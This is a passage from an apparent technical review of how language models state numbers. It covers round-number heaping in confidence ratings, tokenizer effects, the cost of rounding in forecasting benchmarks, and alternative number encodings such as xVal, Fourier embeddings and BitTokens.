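Using bins that hold equal numbers of answers also removes most of the apparent benefit of the 0–20 scale. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 reduced GPT-5.2's error from 0.082 to 0.054 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with equal-count bins. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern.

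The choice of method sometimes matters less. Kim and Kang tried three alternatives to ten-bin calibration error, and the difference between stated and token confidence changed by no more than 0.027 on average. When a model uses only about 20 confidence values, researchers can avoid bins by comparing confidence with accuracy at each value, though rare values will have too few answers for a precise comparison.

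### From numbers to words and back

Heaping also appears when models translate between numbers and words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), 19 models assigned numbers from 0 to 100 to 11 terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". Their average ratings were close to those from studies of people, except for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37.

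The researchers then gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and asked separately what number the word stood for. Across 150 trials, each model returned only 8 to 23 different numbers.

Using few numbers makes some error unavoidable. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, each covers 100/k points, and the average distance to the nearest value is a quarter of that, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its error had to be at least about 1.7 points, and it was 4.5. Llama 3 8B used 12 values, which gives a minimum of 2.1, but its error was 27.7, worse than the average error of 25 it would have had by answering 50 every time.

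Most of the error therefore came from inconsistent translation, not from the small number of values. But the test can't measure the effect of rounding separately, because converting a number into a word already discards detail.

### Whether the tokenizer causes heaping

Neither common tokenization scheme forces a model to write round numbers, since 93 takes as many tokens as 95 under both.

Dai and Wang's sample probably includes models with single-digit and three-digit tokenization. The Qwen3 tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as Altıntaş and colleagues document, so 95 becomes 9|5 and 100 becomes 1|0|0. GPT-5.2 probably uses three-digit tokens, since GPT-5 does and the models released before and after GPT-5.2 appear to use the same tokenizer. The tokenizers of Llama 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less certain because the available evidence is about earlier versions.

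Llama 3 8B, the model added for the scale comparison, has three-digit tokens and did best with the 0–20 scale, as the Qwen3 models did. In the word test by Petridis and colleagues, the two models with three-digit tokens, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, returned 14 and 12 different numbers, while Mistral 7B, which uses single digits, returned 8.

The two Qwen3 models split numbers into tokens the same way, but the larger one usually outputs a confidence of 95 and the smaller one usually outputs 100. Since 100 takes three tokens and 95 takes two, a bias toward shorter outputs doesn't explain the smaller model's answer.

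Tokenization most plausibly matters by affecting which round numbers a model favors. A model with single-digit tokens has to write 9 before it chooses between 90 and 95, while a model with three-digit tokens chooses the whole number at once, and some of those tokens were far more common than others in its training data. Dai and Wang suggest that token frequency causes the clustering on round numbers. They found that when Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B wrote their confidence, multiples of five received 92% and 94% of the probability among the leading candidates, respectively.

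A model that nearly always writes multiples of five must assign them high probability, so that result adds little evidence beyond the heaping itself. Qwen3 also has no token for 95, so token frequency can't explain its preference for 95. The number's frequency in training text could explain it, but that would affect models with any tokenizer. A direct test would compare models that differ only in their tokenizers, as researchers have done for arithmetic.

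### Why people round

People also round their probabilities, and language models learn from what people write. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on what round numbers communicate. English speakers treat multiples of five as round and usually understand them as approximate. Someone can round 52 to "50" without misleading anyone, but saying "52" when the value is 50 suggests false precision. Speakers also choose round numbers when they don't know the exact value or don't want to commit to one.

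By this convention, a model without a precise estimate is right to say 70% instead of 73%, and a person may understand the answer better that way. The convention doesn't help software that uses the score to decide which answers to check, and rounding may give answers of different reliability the same score. Ulmer and colleagues leave open whether chatbots should round.

Rounding conventions also make round numbers more common in text. Ulmer and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in a collection of British English and a highly uneven distribution of numbers in the Pile, a large training corpus. In their own counts of percentages, 100 was especially common in news articles, where people often say they are 100% certain, and 50 was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

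Ulmer and colleagues compared how often confidence values appeared in text with how often models stated them. The rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.47, and the texts may not have been part of the models' training data. Frequency also seems better at explaining why models state round numbers than why they state high ones. If models repeated common percentages, 50 should be a frequent answer, but it was not the most common answer for any of Dai and Wang's six models.

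### The effect of post-training

The training that turns a base model into a chatbot could explain the high numbers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies of reward models, which score responses during this stage. One found that they scored plain statements higher than hedged ones, and another found a bias toward responses that expressed high certainty. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to sound sure regardless of what it knows. However, an earlier study found that this kind of training improved the calibration of stated probabilities.

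Post-training can also change how often a model chooses round numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how base and chat models pick a number from a range. When the range went up to 100, base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, while chat models almost never did. Chat models therefore avoid round numbers when picking freely, even though they favor them when stating their confidence. Neither the tokenizer nor the overall frequency of each number can explain this difference, because both are the same in the two tasks.

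None of these studies isolates the effect of post-training on heaping in stated confidence. Doing so is difficult because base models often don't answer in the requested format. In Kim and Kang's tests, one base model gave a usable answer and probability for only 12% of the questions.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several estimates produces numbers between the round values. In one of Jhang's examples, a model put the chance that a birdwatcher also drove a long-haul truck at 2%. When prompted for five estimates with weights, the model gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, and the weighted average was 1.925%. The extra digits don't necessarily make the estimate more accurate.

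*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites psychological research in which the average of two estimates from the same person was more accurate than a single estimate. When a language model gives five estimates in one response, they are less independent, because the earlier estimates are part of the model's input when it generates the later ones.

Jhang compared four ways of asking on two kinds of problems with known answers. In one, the model had to update a probability after new evidence. In the other, it had to combine two groups' success rates, which the prompt described in terms of either success or failure. The table shows the average error in percentage points across four models.

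| Request | Updating a probability | Combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |
| Step-by-step calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Asking for several estimates made the models less accurate at updating and more accurate at combining groups. Asking for weights as well increased the error in both cases. Giving the same estimates equal weight barely changed the error, so the request for weights seems to have made the estimates themselves worse. Working through the calculation was the most accurate method for both kinds of problem, but it only works for questions whose probability can be calculated.

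## What rounding costs in forecasts of events

If a model estimates that an event has a 72% chance of happening but writes 70%, its expected Brier score worsens by the squared difference between the two probabilities, here 0.02² = 0.0004. Changes this small hardly affect a forecaster's overall accuracy, but rounding can badly distort probabilities close to 0 or 1.

### The cost under the Brier score

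Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it adds at most 0.025² = 0.000625 to the expected score. If the unrounded forecasts are spread evenly, the average cost follows the same formula as the error from binning a time series:

0.05²/12 ≈ 0.0002

Rounding to the nearest 10% costs four times as much, or about 0.0008 on average and 0.0025 at most.

These figures assume that the unrounded estimate was right. If it was wrong, rounding can move it closer to the right value or further away. For example, if the estimate is 97% and the right value is 90%, rounding to 95% reduces the error. As long as the direction of rounding is unrelated to the direction of the error, these gains and losses cancel out and the average cost is still about 0.0002.

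Overconfidence raises the Brier score much more than rounding does. Stating 95% when the true probability is 85% adds 0.01 on average, about 50 times the average increase from rounding to the nearest 5%. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, which adds 0.21² = 0.044 to its score on those answers.

The loss of accuracy from rounding is also hard to detect. On any one question, rounding helps or hurts mainly by chance, depending on whether it moves the forecast toward the outcome. For forecasts of typical accuracy, this effect has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Even if researchers compared the same forecasts before and after rounding, they would need about 12,000 independent questions for the average loss to be twice its standard error.

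### How models compare with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A few months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress. That gap is about 80 times the average amount that rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% adds to the Brier score. At that rate of progress, models would offset the increase from rounding in about five days.

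The gap has since nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

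Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the claim in *Not So Fast*, which argues that the superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It also suggests that the top systems may be partly copying market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market prices they were given. Those forecasters include the superforecaster median, so the result doesn't show that people have an advantage.

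The forecasting platform Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by having professional forecasters answer new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer 2026 difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

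The leading systems are mostly specialized for forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Models do much worse without access to news. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models using only the text of prediction-market questions. Their Brier scores were 0.024 to 0.033 better than always predicting the overall share of events that happened. Even this modest advantage is more than 100 times the average increase in Brier score from rounding forecasts to the nearest 5%.

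### Small probabilities

When a correct probability is changed, the increase in the expected Brier score depends only on the absolute size of the change. Changing 0.1% to 1% therefore adds only 0.000081, the same as changing 50% to 50.9%. In decisions about rare disasters, the ratio between the probabilities matters more.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $1 million. If a model reports 1%, the expected loss appears to be $10 million, and a $5 million safeguard that would prevent the disaster looks worthwhile, although it isn't. If the model instead rounds down to 0%, even a $1,000 safeguard looks like a waste.

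The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors. If the right probability is q and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is worse by

q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))

For small errors, this is approximately (r − q)² / (2q(1 − q)). The denominator shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so the same absolute error carries a larger penalty there. If r is 0 and the event happens, the score is −ln 0, which is infinite, so the expected penalty for reporting 0% is infinite unless the event is impossible. The table compares the two scores.

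| Right probability | Reported probability | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score | Stated expected loss as a multiple of the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.96 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.070 | 1.12 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite | 0 |

Rounding every forecast to the nearest 5% would turn probabilities below 2.5% into 0%. A model that usually gives round numbers can still write 1% or 2%. The requested format may matter more. Metaculus tells its own bots to end with "Probability: ZZ%", on a scale from 0 to 100. This format allows 0.1% but suggests a whole number, and rounding 0.1% to a whole number gives 0%.

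### What coarser scales cost human forecasters

The best evidence on how rounding affects forecasts comes from human forecasters. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 of the volunteers' forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

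Friedman and colleagues asked what intelligence analysts lose by using words or broad categories instead of numbers. One example they give of the danger is the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave it about a 30% chance of success, but their written report called this "a fair chance," which President Kennedy took to mean that the odds were good.

To measure the loss, the researchers divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows the average increase in Brier score per question. Superforecasters here are the top 2% of participants each year.

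| Scale | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official categories, narrow at the ends | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bins | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bins | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bins | 15.0% | 48.6% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because their exact numbers contained the most information. But their percentage losses were also very large because their original scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of one of seven equal bins changes it to 7.1% and raises the score to 0.0051, which is 51 times as high but only 0.005 worse.

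Most of the loss in accuracy was at the ends of the scale. Rounding to seven equal bins worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 85.8% for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins, but by only 1.8% for those in the middle bin. The seven official categories include narrow bins for probabilities of 5% or lower and 95% or higher, and rounding to them worsened superforecasters' scores much less.

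For participants as a whole, rounding extreme forecasts slightly improved the Brier score on the typical question and improved the logarithmic score by more. Many of these forecasts were probably overconfident, so moving them toward the middle helped. Before calculating logarithmic scores, Friedman and colleagues had to change forecasts of 0% and 100%, which made up 19% of the data, to 1% and 99%, because a single wrong one would have made the average infinite.

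People also favored round numbers. Multiples of 10 made up 49% of their forecasts, and other multiples of five made up another 25%. Dai and Wang found more clustering on round numbers in models' confidence ratings, but rating confidence in an answer is a different task from forecasting an event.

For each forecaster, the researchers found the smallest number of bins that did not significantly worsen the typical score. The average for superforecasters was 11.3, while a scale in steps of 5% has 21 values, so the study doesn't show that rounding to the nearest 5% harms even very good forecasters. Finer distinctions may still help, because small losses are hard to detect without many forecasts. An hour of training raised the number by about half a bin, as did working in a team, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

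The participants all gave percentages, and the researchers rounded them afterward. People who had to choose from a few categories might have thought about the questions differently.

### Telling models to avoid round numbers

ForecastBench's and Metaculus's reports compare accuracy but don't measure how often models' forecasts are round numbers. The leading systems' final forecasts may also hide rounding. According to Bastani and colleagues, xAI's entry took the average of eight forecasts for each question. Even if all eight were multiples of five, their average could be any multiple of 0.625 percentage points.

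*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models forecast better when told to avoid round numbers. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) were given 100 questions from ForecastBench. The basic prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%. One of its 37 variations added, "Make sure that your predictions do not unnecessarily favour round numbers."

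This made the Brier score 0.011 worse in the main analysis and 0.007 worse in a simpler one. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts. The paper reports an adjusted p-value of 0.774 for the main analysis, but the correction seems to have been applied twice. Applying it once gives 0.253, which is still not significant.

The experiment could not have detected the benefit of removing rounding. Its standard error was about 0.005, or 25 times the average loss of accuracy from rounding to the nearest 5%. If the prompt did make forecasts worse, it must have changed more than their last digit. The average forecast rose from 45.3% to 47.9%, which suggests that the changes were larger than that. Schoenegger and colleagues don't report whether the models used fewer round numbers, so it isn't clear that the models followed the instruction.

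Another prompt told the models that their forecasts would receive a Brier score and explained how it works. It didn't improve accuracy either.

### Training one model with different scoring rules

Training a model on the score is more effective. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on 7,076 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The model received only news from before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and wrote a probability between 0 and 1. It made eight forecasts per question, and reinforcement learning increased the likelihood of those that scored above the average of the eight.

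The researchers repeated this with five proper scoring rules, which penalize errors differently along the probability scale. The Beta(2,8) rule gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) rule to errors near 50%. The table shows results on 965 new questions, with the logarithmic score written so that lower is better for all three measures.

| Training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
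|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 |

Training on the Brier score improved that score by 0.021, about 100 times the amount by which rounding to the nearest 5% worsens it on average. The differences among the scoring rules are less certain because the main comparison included only one model trained with each. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models each with the logarithmic and Brier rules, average accuracy was nearly the same. The logarithmic rule gave better calibration on average, but its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

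The trained versions also gave low probabilities much more often than the original model, which makes sense because only 28.5% of the test events happened. Turtel and colleagues estimate that most of the improvement from the Brier rule came from correcting forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, and most of the rest from making better use of information.

The tokenizer stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. It doesn't favor rounding either, since 0.7, 0.75 and 0.735 each take three tokens. The original model's poor use of the scale therefore came largely from what it had learned, and further training could correct it. But Turtel and colleagues didn't count round numbers, so their results don't show whether training reduced heaping. A model could become much better calibrated while still writing only multiples of 0.05.

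The weak result for Beta(8,8) shows how much the choice of reward can matter. Under this rule, a small error at a probability of 5% lowers the reward about 110,000 times less than the same error at 50%, so making low probabilities more accurate barely increased the reward. Of the five trained versions, this one also had the highest calibration error. Other differences may have contributed, since it wrote about seven times as many tokens per answer as the version trained with the spherical rule.

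None of the rules taught the model to distinguish very small probabilities. To avoid infinite penalties, Turtel and colleagues treated forecasts below 0.001 as 0.001 and forecasts above 0.999 as 0.999. A forecast of 0 therefore received the same reward as one of 0.0001 or 0.001, although the last two imply expected losses that differ by a factor of ten. Removing the limits wouldn't have been enough to teach the difference. Even if all 7,076 training events had been 0.1% likely, only about seven would have happened, too few to learn much about which were even less likely.

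## Other ways to encode numbers, and the use of reasoning and calculators

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several encodings that give a model a number's value directly, so it doesn't have to assemble the value from digits. Deployed models still mostly represent numbers as digits or groups of digits, and they rely on written reasoning or code for exact calculations.

### xVal: one vector scaled by the value

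In *xVal* (2023), Golkar, Pettee and colleagues give every number the same token. The system scales all the numbers to lie between −5 and 5, then multiplies the token's learned vector by the scaled number to get the model's input. If the largest value in a dataset is 1,000, for example, 72.5 becomes 0.3625, and the model receives 0.3625 times the vector. To write a number, the model predicts the number token, and a separate output layer called a number head produces the value.

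With xVal, 199 and 200 are nearly the same input, although they have no digits in common. On two scientific datasets, xVal was better than existing encodings at interpolating, or handling values between those in its training data.

Its main weakness is the narrow range. The values have to be small because language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, which would erase much of the information in the vector's length if the values were large. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) points out that squeezing every number into this range loses precision. (This is the published version of the paper that found single digits better than three-digit tokens in small models.) A logarithmic scale only partly solves the problem. If 29 powers of ten share the range from 0 to 5, then 72.5 and 72.6 are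 only about 0.0001 apart.

### Fourier number embeddings

Trained models tend to represent numbers as positions on dials. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, build the dials into the input instead of waiting for the model to learn them. The periods are powers of ten, and each dial contributes a cosine and a sine. For 72.5, three dials are enough:

| Period | Position of 72.5 | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
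| 100 | 261° | −0.16 | −0.99 |
| 10 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |

The system pads these six values with zeros to the length of an embedding and adds them to the vector of a shared number token. To write a number, the model produces one pair of coordinates per digit, and the software picks the digit from 0 to 9 whose position on a ten-mark dial is closest to that pair. For 72.5, the pairs should point to 7, 2 and 5. In an example from Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 12345.6789 takes five tokens when digits are grouped in threes, ten when each digit is separate and one with their method.

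A cosine and sine pair always has the same length, so rescaling the activations does no damage. Addition is easy because it only means turning each dial. Multiplication is much harder. The numbers 2 and 3 have the same position on the dial with period 1 because neither has a fractional part, but 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 are on opposite sides of that dial. The network therefore needs information from other dials to find the product's position.

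Kreitner and colleagues prove more generally that a network multiplying in this format has to do the equivalent of converting the dials into digits, multiplying the digits, carrying, and converting the result back. They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y. But this made addition the hard operation, and their attempts to let a model switch between the two formats failed.

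### BitTokens: the bits of a floating-point number

Kreitner and colleagues propose an encoding called BitTokens. It uses a standard 64-bit computer format for decimal numbers, which stores a sign, a power of two and a significand between 1 and 2. In this format, 72.5 is 1.1328125 × 2⁶.

| Part | Bits for 72.5 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sign (1 bit) | 0 | Positive |
| Exponent (11 bits) | 10000000101 | 1,029, minus a fixed offset of 1,023, gives 6 |
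| Significand (52 bits) | 0010001, then 45 zeros | 1 + 1/8 + 1/128 = 1.1328125 |

Each bit becomes one entry in a vector, with −1 for a 0 and 1 for a 1. The system appends the bits of the reciprocal, 1/72.5, which makes division easier to learn. It then pads the vector with zeros and adds it to the number token's learned vector. When the model predicts a number token, its number head gives the probability that each bit is 1. Any bit with a probability above 0.5 becomes a 1, and the software converts the bits back into a number.

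This format suits both multiplication and addition. To multiply two numbers, a network can add their exponents and multiply their significands. To add them, it can line up the significands and then add those. The format can represent numbers up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, but with only 15 to 17 significant digits. It keeps only the leading digits of a 100-digit number, so BitTokens can't produce exact sums of that length.

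The training loss weights all wrong bits equally and ignores numerical distance, as cross-entropy does with digits. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), 8 (1000) has four wrong bits, while 3 (0011), which is further from 7, has only one. Researchers have designed losses that account for distance, but Kreitner and colleagues report that their models worked adequately without one.

### How the encodings compare

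Kreitner and colleagues trained models of 117 million parameters from scratch with each encoding. Each model learned from web text and six number tasks at once, with 30 million examples available for each task. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The table shows how often the models got the exact answer and how many tokens a multiplication problem and its answer took on average.

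| Encoding | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit tokens | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
| Single-digit tokens | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 8.3 |
| Fourier embeddings | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

The test disadvantaged xVal, which was designed for scientific data rather than exact 15-digit arithmetic. The Fourier embeddings did worst at multiplication and division, as one would expect from the proof.

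BitTokens' lead depends heavily on the order of the training problems. The models started with easy problems and moved to harder ones as they improved. Kreitner and colleagues scored accuracy roughly as the share of significant digits before the first error. When the problems came in no particular order, BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.99 to 0.39, below the 0.48 that single-digit tokenization reached under the same conditions. Leaving out the reciprocal cut BitTokens' division score from 0.995 to 0.35.

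Writing a number in one step can also reduce accuracy. In models trained only to average lists of numbers, BitTokens scored 0.53, while single-digit and three-digit tokens scored about 0.97. A model that writes digits runs once for each token, so it can refine its answer as it goes, whereas a model using BitTokens has to finish the whole calculation in one run.

The BitTokens model was also the best at predicting web text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 48.8, compared with 64.2 for single digits and 74.8 for three-digit tokens. But the training program gave each model more training on whatever it did worst, so a model that learned arithmetic early had more training left for text. When the models trained on text alone, all five encodings had perplexities between 28.3 and 32.6. BitTokens therefore did not visibly harm text prediction in these small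 models, but its lead when training included arithmetic is not good evidence that it helps.

### Adding the value to ordinary digits

Dutulescu and colleagues keep the ordinary digit tokens and put a special token in front of each number. A small network computes this token's embedding from the number's digits, its sign, and its length before and after the decimal point. For 72.5, the model reads the special token and then 7, 2, the decimal point and 5. Dutulescu and colleagues considered giving the network the value as a single quantity, but judged this unstable for large numbers and insensitive to small fractions.

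When the model writes a number, it must produce the special token before the value exists. Another small network then estimates the embedding from the model's activations, and the model writes the digits. To prepare the model for these estimates, the training program runs every example twice, once with the true embedding and once with the estimated one, which doubles the computation needed for training.

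The team trained GPT-2 models from scratch on about 22 million problems from the Number Cookbook benchmark, using single-digit tokens and numbers of up to seven digits. The better version of the method raised exact accuracy from 68.7% to 72.4%. The gain was larger for multiplication (24.5% to 36.7%) and for division with the answer as a fraction (46.4% to 64.6%), but accuracy on remainders fell from 7.6% to 5.1%. A simpler method, in which the model first writes how many digits the number will have, did better on multiplication (54.5%) but worse overall (63.3%). The vocabulary contained no ordinary words, so these tests don't measure language ability.

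*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* combines dials with the logarithm of the number's size and a marker for its sign. In one version this encoding replaces the number's text tokens, and in another it accompanies them. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses dials to feed prices into a system that recommends products. This is easier because the encoder never has to turn the model's output back into digits.

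### Why deployed models have kept digits

*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether three alternatives to byte-pair encoding improve arithmetic while preserving language ability. The first converts a model to a tokenizer with controlled digit groups through distillation, which trains the model to imitate another one. The second uses special number encodings, and the third processes text as bytes without a tokenizer's vocabulary. The tests include plain arithmetic problems and problems in which the arithmetic is implicit.

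None of the three offered a better trade-off between arithmetic and language than byte-pair encoding. A model using one of them may still be better at arithmetic, but it would lose some language ability. The BitTokens results were more encouraging, but they came from small models trained on far more arithmetic than ordinary training text contains.

According to Ni, switching an existing model to xVal would also mean replacing the embeddings and output layer for all numbers, which would take nearly as much work as training the model again. Changing how a model encodes numbers without retraining it can make accuracy collapse, as happened when Hugging Face switched Llama 3 to single digits.

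An encoding based only on value can also lose information when it is used on ordinary text. It gives 72.5 and 72.50 the same input, though the extra zero matters in a price or a measurement, and it doesn't distinguish software version 9.11 from the decimal 9.11. Kreitner and colleagues leave several problems to future work, including finding numbers reliably in text, handling different notations and deciding how many decimal places to write. Their parser doesn't yet read scientific notation as a single number.

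Two recent open models, Arcee Trinity Large and Cohere's Tiny Aya, make a smaller change by grouping digits from the right without altering the rest of the system. Users can get much the same grouping in other models by writing numbers with commas.

### Reasoning as a substitute

The strongest objection to all this work is that a model able to reason at length, or to run code, doesn't need a better encoding. Kreitner and colleagues tested the claim about reasoning on eight leading models from 2025, giving them 500 problems per task and telling them not to use tools. The table shows GPT-5's exact accuracy at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and the average number of tokens it generated per problem at the highest setting. It generated about 21 tokens per problem at the lowest setting.

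| Task | Accuracy, lowest setting | Accuracy, highest setting | Tokens, highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 |
| Exponents and roots | 2.4% | 46.8% | 28,086 |

Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that the closed models used a calculator anyway, so they treat these accuracies as upper limits.

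Reasoning changed the ranking of the models. At the lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to use single-digit tokens, beat GPT-5 on multiplication (20.6% against 14.2%), although it generated about 100 tokens to GPT-5's 21. At the highest setting, it reached 42.2% with 11,901 tokens per problem. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which uses three-digit tokens like GPT-5, got 87.2% right with 1,820 tokens per problem. How well a model has learned to work through a multiplication evidently matters more than how its tokenizer splits the numbers, at least once the model has room to reason.

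The objection is therefore largely right about accuracy on single calculations, but weaker on the number of tokens used. GPT-5 used almost 9,000 tokens for a multiplication that takes a few with BitTokens, and a task may require hundreds of multiplications.

Ni measured the same trade-off in 2026 with Gemini 3. Extended reasoning used 6,247 tokens per request, 21 times as many as minimal reasoning. It greatly improved accuracy on longer numbers, as described earlier, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. Ni attributes the drop to overthinking. Gemini's visible answers were longer with minimal reasoning (169 tokens) than with extended reasoning (38 tokens), so it may have done some of its working there.

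On the longer numbers, extended reasoning raised accuracy by 28.7 points on procedural tasks such as arithmetic, and by 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting their format. Ni's explanation is that reasoning lets a model work through intermediate steps but can't change how numbers enter it. But the models were already better at comparing and converting, so they also had less room to improve.

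### Code and built-in calculators

Running code takes less compute than generating thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the result is exact if the code is right. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided the other models' large drop in accuracy on long numbers, usually by writing a short Python script. Its remaining errors occurred when it answered without calling the tool or miscopied the tool's result.

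A model that uses a calculator still has to find the right quantities, keep track of their units and set up the right calculation. The result then passes back through the model's tokens, so the encoding can still matter when the result is long. Ni recommends code for work in finance, engineering and medicine, but says someone should check the generated equation before trusting the answer. Models can also make mistakes just reading the numbers. On Ni's test of questions about lists of numbers, Gemini 3 got 66.3% right with minimal reasoning and 69.2% with extended reasoning, while GPT-5.4 got 98.3%.

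Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, put a calculator inside the model to avoid the round trip. They left the weights of Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and added a module with 17 million parameters after an early layer. It works in three steps:

1. When the user's message ends, the module picks out the digits of both numbers and the operation from the model's activations.
2. Ordinary program code, running on the same chip as the model, does the calculation.
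3. The module feeds the result into the activations while the model writes its answer. Learned gates can shut this input off when the question involves no arithmetic.

The program code in the middle can't pass an error signal back to the first step. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained that step on examples labeled with the correct numbers and operation.

On a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, the modified model got 99% of additions, subtractions and multiplications right and 98% of divisions. A version of Llama with the same number of extra parameters but no calculator, trained on the same problems, got only 22% of multiplications right.

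Tokenization affected even this design. Because Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, the fourth digit of a number always begins the second token, but the ones digit can fall anywhere in the last token. When Dietz and Klakow lined up the calculator's inputs by the ones digit, as people do on paper, the module often failed to learn. Lining them up by the first digit solved the problem.

The calculator handles numbers only up to a length fixed before training, ten digits in this version. It ran once per problem and did not cover word problems. Dietz and Klakow suggest leaving longer calculations to external tools.

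### Errors that a calculator can't fix

A calculator needs numbers and an operation, so it can't help a model grade an essay from 1 to 5 or say how sure it is of an answer, because no formula produces those numbers. Code can subtract a grader's measured preference for certain scores, but the model still has to grade the essay first.

Forecasts often combine estimation and arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates an event's probability at 10%, then reads a report that it estimates is three times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. Code will do this calculation exactly, but the result will still be wrong if the model's estimates are wrong. If the report is really only twice as likely to appear, the right answer is 2/11, or about 18%.

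Better number encodings don't solve this either, because models can already write any percentage with ordinary digits.

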